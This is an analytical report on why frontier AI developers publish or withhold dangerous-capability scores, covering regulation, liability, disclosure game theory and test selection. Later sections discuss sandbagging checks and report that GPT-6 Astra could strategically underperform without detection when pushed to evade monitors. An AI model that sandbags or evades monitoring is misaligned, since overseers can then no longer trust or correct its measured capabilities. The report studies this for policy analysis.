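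Kahn and Bove suggested the episode could hurt Anthropic's planned stock market listing, because investors would wonder whether the government might switch off its models again. That is a sensible guess, but neither reporter cites an investor who changed their mind.

Anthropic's defence depended on comparison with its rivals, and the company has since tried to make such comparisons standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The four criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak works for, how little effort an attack would then need, how easily other people could find the technique, and how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. Under the last criterion, a jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models already offer would score low. A developer suspected of releasing something uniquely dangerous therefore has a reason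 to want its rivals' results beside its own, at least when the results are close.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol is the strongest. The company says it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group consisted of around 20 companies and that the government had approved them.

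OpenAI still advertised Sol as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. It said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for Chrome's code engine, while producing about a third as much text. It also said Sol fell short of "Critical", the level above High and the highest in its framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Its release was restricted even though it was below Critical.

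OpenAI accepted the restriction but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington for testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After the testing, it scheduled a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied that companies needed no permission and that the timing was entirely up to them.

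AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had no published criteria and relied on pressure, and that developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence than Fable 5 that capability itself brings restrictions. Officials asked for the limits after OpenAI briefed them on what the models could do, and no jailbreak was reported. But OpenAI does not connect the request to any particular score in its account, and officials may have been more cautious than usual because of the dispute with Anthropic. The limits also did OpenAI only modest harm, since it lost 13 days of general sales and could use the time to test its safeguards on real customers.

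### A classified test

A score may matter more directly under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

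Here a model's status depends on a dangerous capability evaluation, and the developer can't choose a favorable test. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that companies may not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold, because the criteria are secret. It also says a voluntary scheme could become a requirement in practice if most of the industry takes part.

Customers may not learn the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had completed the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive.

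According to Semafor's *View*, which cites reporting by Politico, the reviews would cover only US developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. The government may therefore be sorting models by hazard without publishing a ranking that customers could use. A developer just above the cutoff would face up to a month of review without the publicity of a high score, and could avoid the review by scoring slightly lower.

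### What the statutes require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers based on how much computing power they use in training, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Test results don't affect whether a company is covered. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, along with their results. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

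SB 53 makes each developer's own framework binding, so a result that crosses the developer's threshold can have legal consequences, even though the law sets no passing score or common test. The first public dispute over this came within weeks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the model's High rating in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in testing. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny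 an investigation. If the office is investigating and the claim holds up, penalties could run into millions of dollars. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. A less cautious company with the same test results could have rated the model lower and avoided this complaint. SB 53 also lets developers write and revise their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise little and keep their thresholds vague.

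New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act gives test results a small formal role. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can fall into this group because of high-impact capabilities, which regulators may assess with benchmarks among other tools. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on several criteria, including benchmark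 results, the model's size and its number of business users. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so.

Frontier models generally exceed the computing limit, so a low hazard score would not usually exempt a developer from the Act. A covered developer must evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how. Signatories set their own risk tiers and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. A high result can oblige the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back, as it can under the developer's own framework. However, the report is mainly for a regulator rather than for customers comparing products.

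### What a score could prove in court

Anyone who sues a developer for negligence in the United States has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts consider, among other things, whether the developer could have foreseen the danger, and a high hazard score makes this much easier to prove. If a developer had reported that its model could break into simulated hospital networks, and a criminal then used the model against a real hospital, the developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

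A developer might still be liable when a criminal misuses its model. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators who neglect security remain liable for harm caused by third parties, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their models.

The US judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

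where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs $5 million and would prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. If the developer has good reason to put the chance of the attack at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 million and it can reasonably do without the filter. If a high score raises the estimate to 1%, the expected loss becomes $10 million, and leaving out the filter is negligent. Courts seldom have numbers this clear, but a hazard score would push the estimate in that direction.

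On this reasoning, a developer might prefer not to run the test at all. Kierans and colleagues discuss a 1932 case that suggests why this could fail. A tugboat's crew missed weather reports warning of a storm because the tug had no working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault, even though tugs commonly went without receivers. Not knowing about the storm was no defence, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

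Dangerous capability evaluations serve much the same purpose as that radio. They cost little compared with a disaster, and most frontier developers already run them, so a court might well ask why one had not. Kierans and colleagues go further, arguing that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already count legally as evidence of reasonable practice. How a court would apply any of this to an AI model is still uncertain.

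Keeping a score private also carries legal risk, because the other side can demand internal documents once a case is under way. Ropes & Gray warns that courts might even order companies to hand over data from the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. An unpublished high score is as good evidence of what the developer knew as a published one, and it adds a suspicion of concealment like the one that damaged Volkswagen and Merck. However, a published score helps a plaintiff build the plausible case that is usually needed before demanding documents.

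Misstating a result would probably be worse than publishing a bad one, because the developer could then be accused of deception rather than carelessness. It could also violate California's SB 53. If the company sells shares, investors could sue over false statements that affected the price. This risk is becoming more relevant to Anthropic, which filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June.

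Publishing a high score can also help a developer's legal defence, because it shows that the developer looked for the danger and warned people about it. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough safety records can significantly reduce a company's liability. The comparison is imperfect because US nuclear operators have a legal cap on what they must pay after an accident, and the research concerned records of good management, not alarming test results. A developer that published a high score and then did nothing about it would give plaintiffs strong evidence that it knew of the danger and failed to act.

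A ranking could be used in court to compare a developer's model with its rivals. If a dozen other models could have helped the attacker just as well, a developer can argue that its own made little difference, much as Anthropic did over Amazon's jailbreak. The developer ranked first would find that argument harder to make, and if it had advertised its lead, the plaintiff's lawyers would presumably use the advertisement as evidence.

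## Why withholding a score can pay when two audiences read it

A published hazard score can attract customers, but it can also bring restrictions or be used as evidence in court. A developer therefore has reason to publish a score only when the benefit outweighs the harm. Readers can work this out, and may take silence as a sign of a bad score. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that know more about their products than buyers do. They found that staying silent is hard when there is only one kind of reader and much easier when there are two.

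### Why silence fails with one audience

Suppose only customers read the scores, and they pay more for a model with a higher one. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller would then reveal everything. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

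Economists call this process unravelling. If many developers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and none of them publishes, customers assume that each has the average score, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 0.25. Those above 0.25 then publish too, and the average falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001, and almost every developer has published.

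Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would disclose their quality. More surprisingly, he found that a monopolist would too, because buyers suspect the worst of any seller who withholds information. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. By this reasoning, a law requiring disclosure changes nothing because sellers already disclose, so developers with only one audience would have no reason to resist it.

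The argument requires that disclosure is truthful, costs nothing and is easy to check, and that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyers in his main model could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is more than most real buyers can do.

### Costs and doubts

Companies do withhold information in practice, and *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) cites several explanations. Two of the earliest came from the accounting researchers Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, and Ronald Dye, in 1985.

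Verrecchia's explanation is that publishing has a cost, such as giving useful information to rivals. Suppose a developer gains 10 times the score customers believe it has, and loses 1 by publishing. If all developers below some score t stay silent, customers estimate their average score as t/2. A developer at t gets 10t − 1 by publishing and 5t by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 0.2. Developers below 0.2 therefore stay silent, and customers cannot tell a score of 0.19 from 0.

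Dye's explanation is that readers may doubt whether the company has anything to disclose. If only half of developers have run a test, the silent group includes many who have no result, and their models would score 0.5 on average. This raises the group's average, so developers with poor results look better by staying silent. With the same spread of scores and no cost of publishing, a developer that has run the test stays silent if it scored below about 0.41. Even if 90% have run it, the cutoff is about 0.24. Dangerous capability evaluations fit this explanation well because no developer has to run a standard set of them, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer skipped a test or withheld the result.

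In both explanations, only developers with low scores stay silent, so a developer that hides a high score must have a different reason.

### Audiences with opposed interests

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who makes unverifiable claims to two listeners, each of whom then decides what to do. Grossman gives the example of a doctor claiming to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 had the world's strongest cyber capabilities is a similar boast, though a benchmark score gives outsiders more to check.

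A second audience can make such boasts more believable. In an invented example, a developer's model is either strong or weak at hacking. The developer gains 5 if customers rightly believe the model is strong, but only 2 if they wrongly believe it, because disappointed customers soon leave. It loses 3 if a regulator believes the model is strong, whether or not it is. In private, every developer would claim strength to customers and weakness to the regulator, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, however, a developer with a strong model gains 5 − 3 = 2 by claiming strength, while one with a weak model would lose 3 − 2 = 1. Only developers with strong models make the claim, so both audiences can believe it.

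Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It partly answers the critics who dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview as marketing, because a company that expects officials to act on what it says has a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But the effect depends on the size of the penalty. If the developer in the example stood to lose 6 instead of 3, it would not claim strength in public even if its model were strong.

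A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the candidate will read them. Similarly, a developer might privately tell a government agency about a model's weaknesses but not do so in front of its customers.

Sometimes the speaker does best by telling neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both will stay as long as they think they have a fair chance, but the loser will leave once the boss names the winner, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. A developer is in much the same position if customers will buy on its general reputation and regulators will not act without evidence.

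The audience that matters more varies from case to case. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms kept an accounting method that increased their reported profits and probably their tax bills. This puzzled economists, and Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms wanted to look profitable to investors, who saw the same figures as the tax office. Like those firms, a developer that advertises a record score for hacking accepts a worse response from one audience to impress another.

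Two other papers come closer to the developer's problem. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, considered a firm that raises money while a competitor watches the terms of the deal. In the reasonable outcomes of their model, the firm's expected gross profit, calculated before it learns its private information, is as high as possible. Often, firms with good and bad prospects then behave alike, so observers cannot tell them apart. Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, modelled a manager who wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. The manager publishes only some of the information, and the rest can be good or bad.

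### A worked example

Withholding a score can also pay when the second reader is a regulator. In an illustrative example, a developer has a hazard score between 0 and 1, and readers consider every value equally likely until they learn more. The developer can publish the exact score or say nothing. It gains 10 times the score that readers believe it has, but if that belief is 0.6 or more, a regulator steps in and the developer loses 7.

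A developer that publishes 0.59 gets 5.9. One that publishes 0.6 gets 6 − 7 = −1, and even a perfect score gets only 10 − 7 = 3. Developers that score 0.6 or higher would therefore like readers to believe they scored below 0.6, but not too far below.

Let m be the score readers attribute to a silent developer. An equilibrium is a situation in which no developer would do better by changing what it publishes, and readers' estimates are right on average. Suppose m lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A silent developer then gets 10m, which is more than 3, so every developer at or above 0.6 stays silent. Developers below m stay silent too, because readers overestimate them. Only those between m and 0.6 publish.

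The silent developers thus occupy a stretch of length m at the bottom of the scale and a stretch of 0.4 at the top. Their average score is the total of their scores, m²/2 + 0.32, divided by m + 0.4. For readers to be right on average, this must equal m:

m²/2 + 0.32 = m(m + 0.4)

m² + 0.8m − 0.64 = 0

m = (−0.8 + √3.2) / 2 ≈ 0.494.

Readers therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 0.494, which is worth 4.94 to the developer. Developers publish scores between 0.494 and 0.6 and withhold the rest, which make up about 89% of all results. Unravelling starts, because a developer at 0.55 still gains by publishing, but it stops almost immediately. Silent developers with high scores keep the group's average up, so readers don't take silence as a sign of a low score.

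In a second equilibrium, every developer publishes. This requires readers to assume that a silent developer has a score of exactly 0.6, the most damaging score. Silence then has a payoff of −1, so no developer can do better by withholding a score. If readers instead assumed the lowest possible score (0), as Grossman's apple buyers do, a developer with a score of 0.65 would rather stay silent for a payoff of 0 than publish for a payoff of −0.5.

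The second equilibrium is not absurd, since a regulator might well suspect that a silent developer has just crossed the line. But the developer would much prefer the silent equilibrium. Before it knows its score, it expects 5.0 there, the highest average it could get under any disclosure policy in this example. Readers' estimates average 0.5 because they are right on average, and no estimate reaches 0.6. If the reasoning of Gertner and colleagues carries over from financing deals to test scores, it favours the silent equilibrium.

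### What a compulsory ranking would take away

Now suppose somebody publishes every developer's score on one scale, whether or not the developers agree. Before learning its score, a developer expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 from customers and has a 40% chance of losing 7 because of the regulator, so its expected payoff is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2, compared with 5.0 without the ranking. The regulator accounts for the whole difference, because customers form the same estimate on average either way. The developer can therefore benefit from silence without fooling customers.

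Learning its score would not win a developer over to the ranking either, as these four cases show:

| Score | Payoff in silent equilibrium | Payoff under compulsory ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.94 (withheld) | 2.00 | −2.94 |
| 0.55 | 5.50 (published) | 5.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 4.94 (withheld) | −0.50 | −5.44 |
| 0.95 | 4.94 (withheld) | 2.50 | −2.44 |

Compulsory publication makes no difference to developers scoring between 0.494 and 0.6, who publish anyway, but all the others lose. A developer that has only just reached 0.6 loses the most, about 5.9. Seeing which developers object can therefore help tell the explanations apart. If costs or doubts were the only obstacles, only developers with low scores would object to compulsory publication. With two opposed audiences, developers with high scores object as well.

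A ranking also takes away choices that a developer would keep if it only had to publish something, such as which scale to use and which results to report. In a variation on his main model, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only some of the facts about a product, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs ten unrelated tests, with scores again spread evenly from 0 to 1, its best three will average about 0.82, compared with about 0.5 for all ten. A reader who knows about the other seven can allow for this, but one who thinks there were only three tests will be badly misled. A developer worried about regulators could report its three lowest results instead.

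A developer can also report on a coarse scale, such as a risk level instead of a percentage. If the developers in the worked example may publish any true range, there is an equilibrium in which those at 0.15 or above say only "at least 0.15", except for a few just below 0.6 that publish exact scores. Readers estimate the group's average score at about 0.575, so a developer with 0.95 gets 5.75 instead of the 4.94 it would get by staying silent. A ranking by exact score would remove this advantage.

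A ranking also takes away the developer's choice of comparison. In the worked example, the regulator acts at a fixed level of danger, but a ranking always has a first place, so it could draw a regulator's attention to the leader even if no model in it is dangerous. A ranking could also help a developer whose rivals score nearly as high, as Anthropic argued when officials restricted Fable 5. If customers paid a premium for first place, some leaders would welcome a ranking. A developer with a perfect score loses only 1.94 by moving from the silent equilibrium to the ranking, so a premium of 2 would make it prefer the ranking.

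Third, a public ranking takes away a developer's control over who sees its score. If a developer with a score of 0.9 could show it to customers in confidence, while the regulator knew nothing and assumed 0.5, the developer would get 9. A developer's average payoff before it learned its score would still be 5.0, because low scorers would lose what high scorers gained. Telling only the regulator would lower the average payoff by 2.8, the same amount as a public ranking.

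The confidential tests that the US government now runs should therefore make developers more willing to publish high scores, unless they are worried about courts, rivals or foreign regulators. Once the regulator knows the score, telling customers does the developer no further harm with the regulator, and the original unravelling argument applies again. In June, OpenAI briefed the government on GPT-5.6 and then advertised the model's cyber skills, which fits this argument. But it had advertised GPT-5.5-Cyber only days earlier, so the briefing may have made no difference.

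### How far the example holds

Weak elicitation can make published hazard scores too low, so they are less trustworthy than the example assumes. Grossman suggested that sellers can offer warranties when buyers cannot check quality, since a promise to pay for breakdowns fully compensates the buyer whatever the quality. An AI developer's promise to pay for a cyberattack or an epidemic would be worth much less, because the damage could bankrupt the company and most victims would not be its customers.

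Assuming a single known threshold is also a simplification, since the US government keeps its cyber threshold secret and other regulators use different criteria. But a developer can still withhold both low and high scores when it is unsure of the regulator's threshold. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which it publishes only scores between about 0.31 and 0.52.

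The regulator's behaviour matters more. In the example, it acts on its best estimate of the score, which is 0.494 for a silent developer, so it leaves that developer alone. Yet about 45% of silent developers (0.4 / 0.894) have scores of 0.6 or more. A cautious regulator might consider that chance too high and treat every silent developer as dangerous. Silence would then bring the penalty of 7 as well, and unravelling would continue until every developer disclosed its score. The penalty that depends on the score may also be much smaller than 7, since hiding a score would not exempt a developer from SB 53 or, usually, from the EU's AI Act. With a smaller penalty, more developers would disclose their scores.

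The example also covers only one launch. Grossman assumed that seller and buyer had no long-term relationship because he wanted the conditions most favorable to hiding information. Frontier developers release new models every few months. If a developer publishes 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56 for three successive models and then stops, readers will probably guess that the fourth has passed 0.6. To avoid this, the developer would have to withhold scores from the start or find a reason to change the test.

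Regulators can also change the disclosure rules if they think companies hide too much. Suijs and Wielhouwer modelled two firms that compete for an investor's money and decide how informative their reports will be before they know the results. A regulator can impose a stricter standard, but only at a cost. The firms mostly disclose just enough to make regulation not worth that cost. In many cases, one firm has to disclose more than the other, which allows free-riding and can make self-regulation fail. Their example is hedge funds, which did not disclose enough to prevent new disclosure laws in the United States and Europe. If frontier developers behave like these firms, part of what they publish in system cards is meant to prevent stricter rules, and each would prefer that a rival published the most revealing results.

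In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games like those of Farrell and Gibbons in a laboratory. They found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed the communication between the sender and the first audience, which gives the basic idea some experimental support. Nobody could check the senders' claims, however, so the experiment does not directly test whether companies withhold verifiable scores.

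The worked example fits some hazards better than others. It predicts that developers will hide their highest scores, but Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in cybersecurity. They expected either to gain more from customers than the example assumes or to lose less from regulators' reactions. But hardly any legitimate customer would pay for skill at making biological weapons. If only regulators care about a score, unravelling runs in reverse, so developers with safe results publish them and a silent developer looks dangerous. This matches the earlier practice of citing low scores to justify a release.

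## How developers choose, alter and drop tests

A developer that publishes a dangerous capability score still decides much of what readers will conclude from it. It chooses the test and its version, which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into drawing out good answers, whether safeguards are on, and which other scores to show beside the result. It can also stop running a test. Most of these choices can have sound technical reasons, so a choice that favors the developer does not prove that it meant to mislead. But some of them change a score by more than the gap between two rival models, and readers can allow for that only if the developer explains what it did.

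### Three reports judged against one standard

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it report how many questions a test has, how they marked the answers, exactly which version of the model took the test and what result would count as a sign of danger. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could in principle meet every requirement with a poor test.

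Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM. For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements together, occasionally by vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging developers against their own standard for reporting.

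The checklist has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives such as human and automated marking are counted as one. Of the 23, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partially, and seven were not met by any. No developer printed an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about the model's capability.

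The figure of 16 makes each report look better than it was, because it takes the best treatment of each criterion from across all three. Google's best test descriptions met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to them, and Anthropic's best met 11 of 23. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, the test on faulty laboratory instructions, met 11 of 20, but its account of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22.

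These findings describe spring 2025, and developers have since published much more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, has sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. But a long report can still leave STREAM's more basic questions unanswered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, welcomed the Argon report's 217 pages but found it frustrating because he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

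### An easier version of the same test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models solve problems in laboratory protocols. In its o3 report, OpenAI reported a score of 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio ran that version on both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

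A simple calculation shows how the harder version can expose a difference that the easier one hides. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right on

0.81⁵ ≈ 35% of questions,

while a model that judges 85% correctly gets all five right on

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%.

Raising accuracy on single statements from 81% to 85% is enough to produce a nine-point gap on whole questions. The 81% and 85% are invented to match the results, and real questions are not this uniform. When a model has to find only one answer, it can often succeed while misjudging several of the others.

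Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, though 59% would be a surprisingly low ceiling. Chance is another possible explanation, but OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for the test that would help readers judge this. The o3 report also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one.

The example is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to hide progress. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored an established standard. OpenAI also stated which version it had used, and Reed and colleagues praise it for explaining clearly, in the same report, that it had rewritten ProtocolQA. Even so, a ranking based only on the reported virology scores would have shown o1 and o3 as equal.

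Developers still use modified tests. The November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz describes it, lists five tests of a model's ability to speed up AI research, including "MLE-Bench Revised" and "PostTrainBench Lite". Scores on these versions may not be comparable with scores on the originals.

The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of version. On OpenAI's own biology tests for the High threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, and on those for the Critical threshold it did slightly better overall. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two experts judged the new model weak at thinking up threats. OpenAI included all these results in the system card. Readers would have concluded that the model had made almost no progress in biology if OpenAI had published only its own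 tests, and that it had improved greatly if OpenAI had published only Sequitur's. Mowshowitz suggests in his review of GPT-5.5's system card that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google should each run every test that any of them runs, which would make it much harder to report results selectively.

### Which copy of the model, and how hard it tries

Training produces a series of saved copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints. Outside testers often receive one before the developer has chosen the copy that customers will use. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the UK's AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of that model for three working days, and thought this left time only for limited automated tests. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio's report on its next OpenAI assessment, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, distinguished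 a "representative launch candidate" from other copies, which helps readers judge how far the results apply to the released model. Testing an early copy can understate the danger, as happened in some tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

Even honest measurements become misleading if the developer chooses which to report after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests eight snapshots with the same true ability, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the lowest and highest scores will each be about 4.3 points from the true score. By reporting only the lowest, the developer would probably understate the model's ability without falsifying anything. This is one reason STREAM calls for developers to report how many runs lie behind a score and how much they varied.

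Developers also choose how much reasoning a model can use during a test. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 release of GPT-5.6, which covered areas such as forbidden content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings customers can use because, it said, those settings account for the vast majority of usage. When it presented a new biology model in October, it reported scores on useful scientific work at the highest reasoning budget it had tried. Both choices are defensible, since everyday behaviour should be measured under everyday conditions and scientists want to know the best a model can do. But a reader comparing the two sets of results would see scientific skill measured at high reasoning effort and safety measured at low effort.

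The relevant hazard score is the one a model gets at its highest effort, because an attacker will use whatever works. GPT-5.5-Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it expects the difference to matter. Mowshowitz thinks this is fine in most cases. However, the developer must correctly predict which scores extra computing power would raise, and on CyberGym more reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's score.

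Developers sometimes admit that their elicitation was too weak. One test of Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could time rare harmful actions for the greatest effect. Anthropic acknowledged that it had under-elicited the model enough to reduce its confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. The low score was informative only because Anthropic published this warning with it.

A model could also hold back on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 by randomly sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses. Another Claude model checked them for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and a researcher reviewed its findings on the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but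 acknowledged that this check could easily miss a subtle form.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model could strategically underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra made so little progress on OpenAI's biology tests for a similar reason. The disagreement among that model's evaluators fits his suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that their tests measure different skills. If Mowshowitz is right, a low hazard score could mislead the developer as well as the card's readers.

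### Scores with and without safeguards

Two OpenAI products, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra, are the clearest recent demonstration of how safeguards affect a score. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model, to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it shares its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

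OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and Rosalind on their knowledge of biological risk, using a test developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It asked each question 32 times and took the most frequent answer. Astra scored 63.3% and refused 29.2% of questions, while Rosalind scored 78.3% and refused 9.4%. To allow for ability that safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also calculated a score for Rosalind that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0%.

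This test's indicative threshold for high capability is 80%. The same weights can score almost 17 points below it, just under it or five points above it, depending on how often the model refuses and how OpenAI counts the refusals. The highest figure probably overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI nevertheless used the adjusted scores, which put Rosalind above the threshold in three of four tests, and kept the more serious classification, when it could have made the model look less dangerous by reporting only Astra's 63.3%.

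Earlier reporting gave readers much less information. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had disclosed about what their models could do without safeguards and how they behaved with them. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had not published corresponding results with safeguards on. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. The comparison was partly out of date when it appeared in July 2025, because it described OpenAI's safety report on o3, published in April, as still to come.

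Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why one kind of score isn't enough. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
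|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when models are ranked only on knowledge, but much like Gemini 1.5 Pro when they are ranked only on compliance, although o1 knew far more than Gemini that a thief or a skilled attacker could use. A developer that could publish either score would choose knowledge to impress customers and probably compliance to reassure a regulator, except for GPT-4o, which looks bad on both. These models are now old and the researchers call the exercise a proof of concept, so the change in ranking matters more than the percentages.

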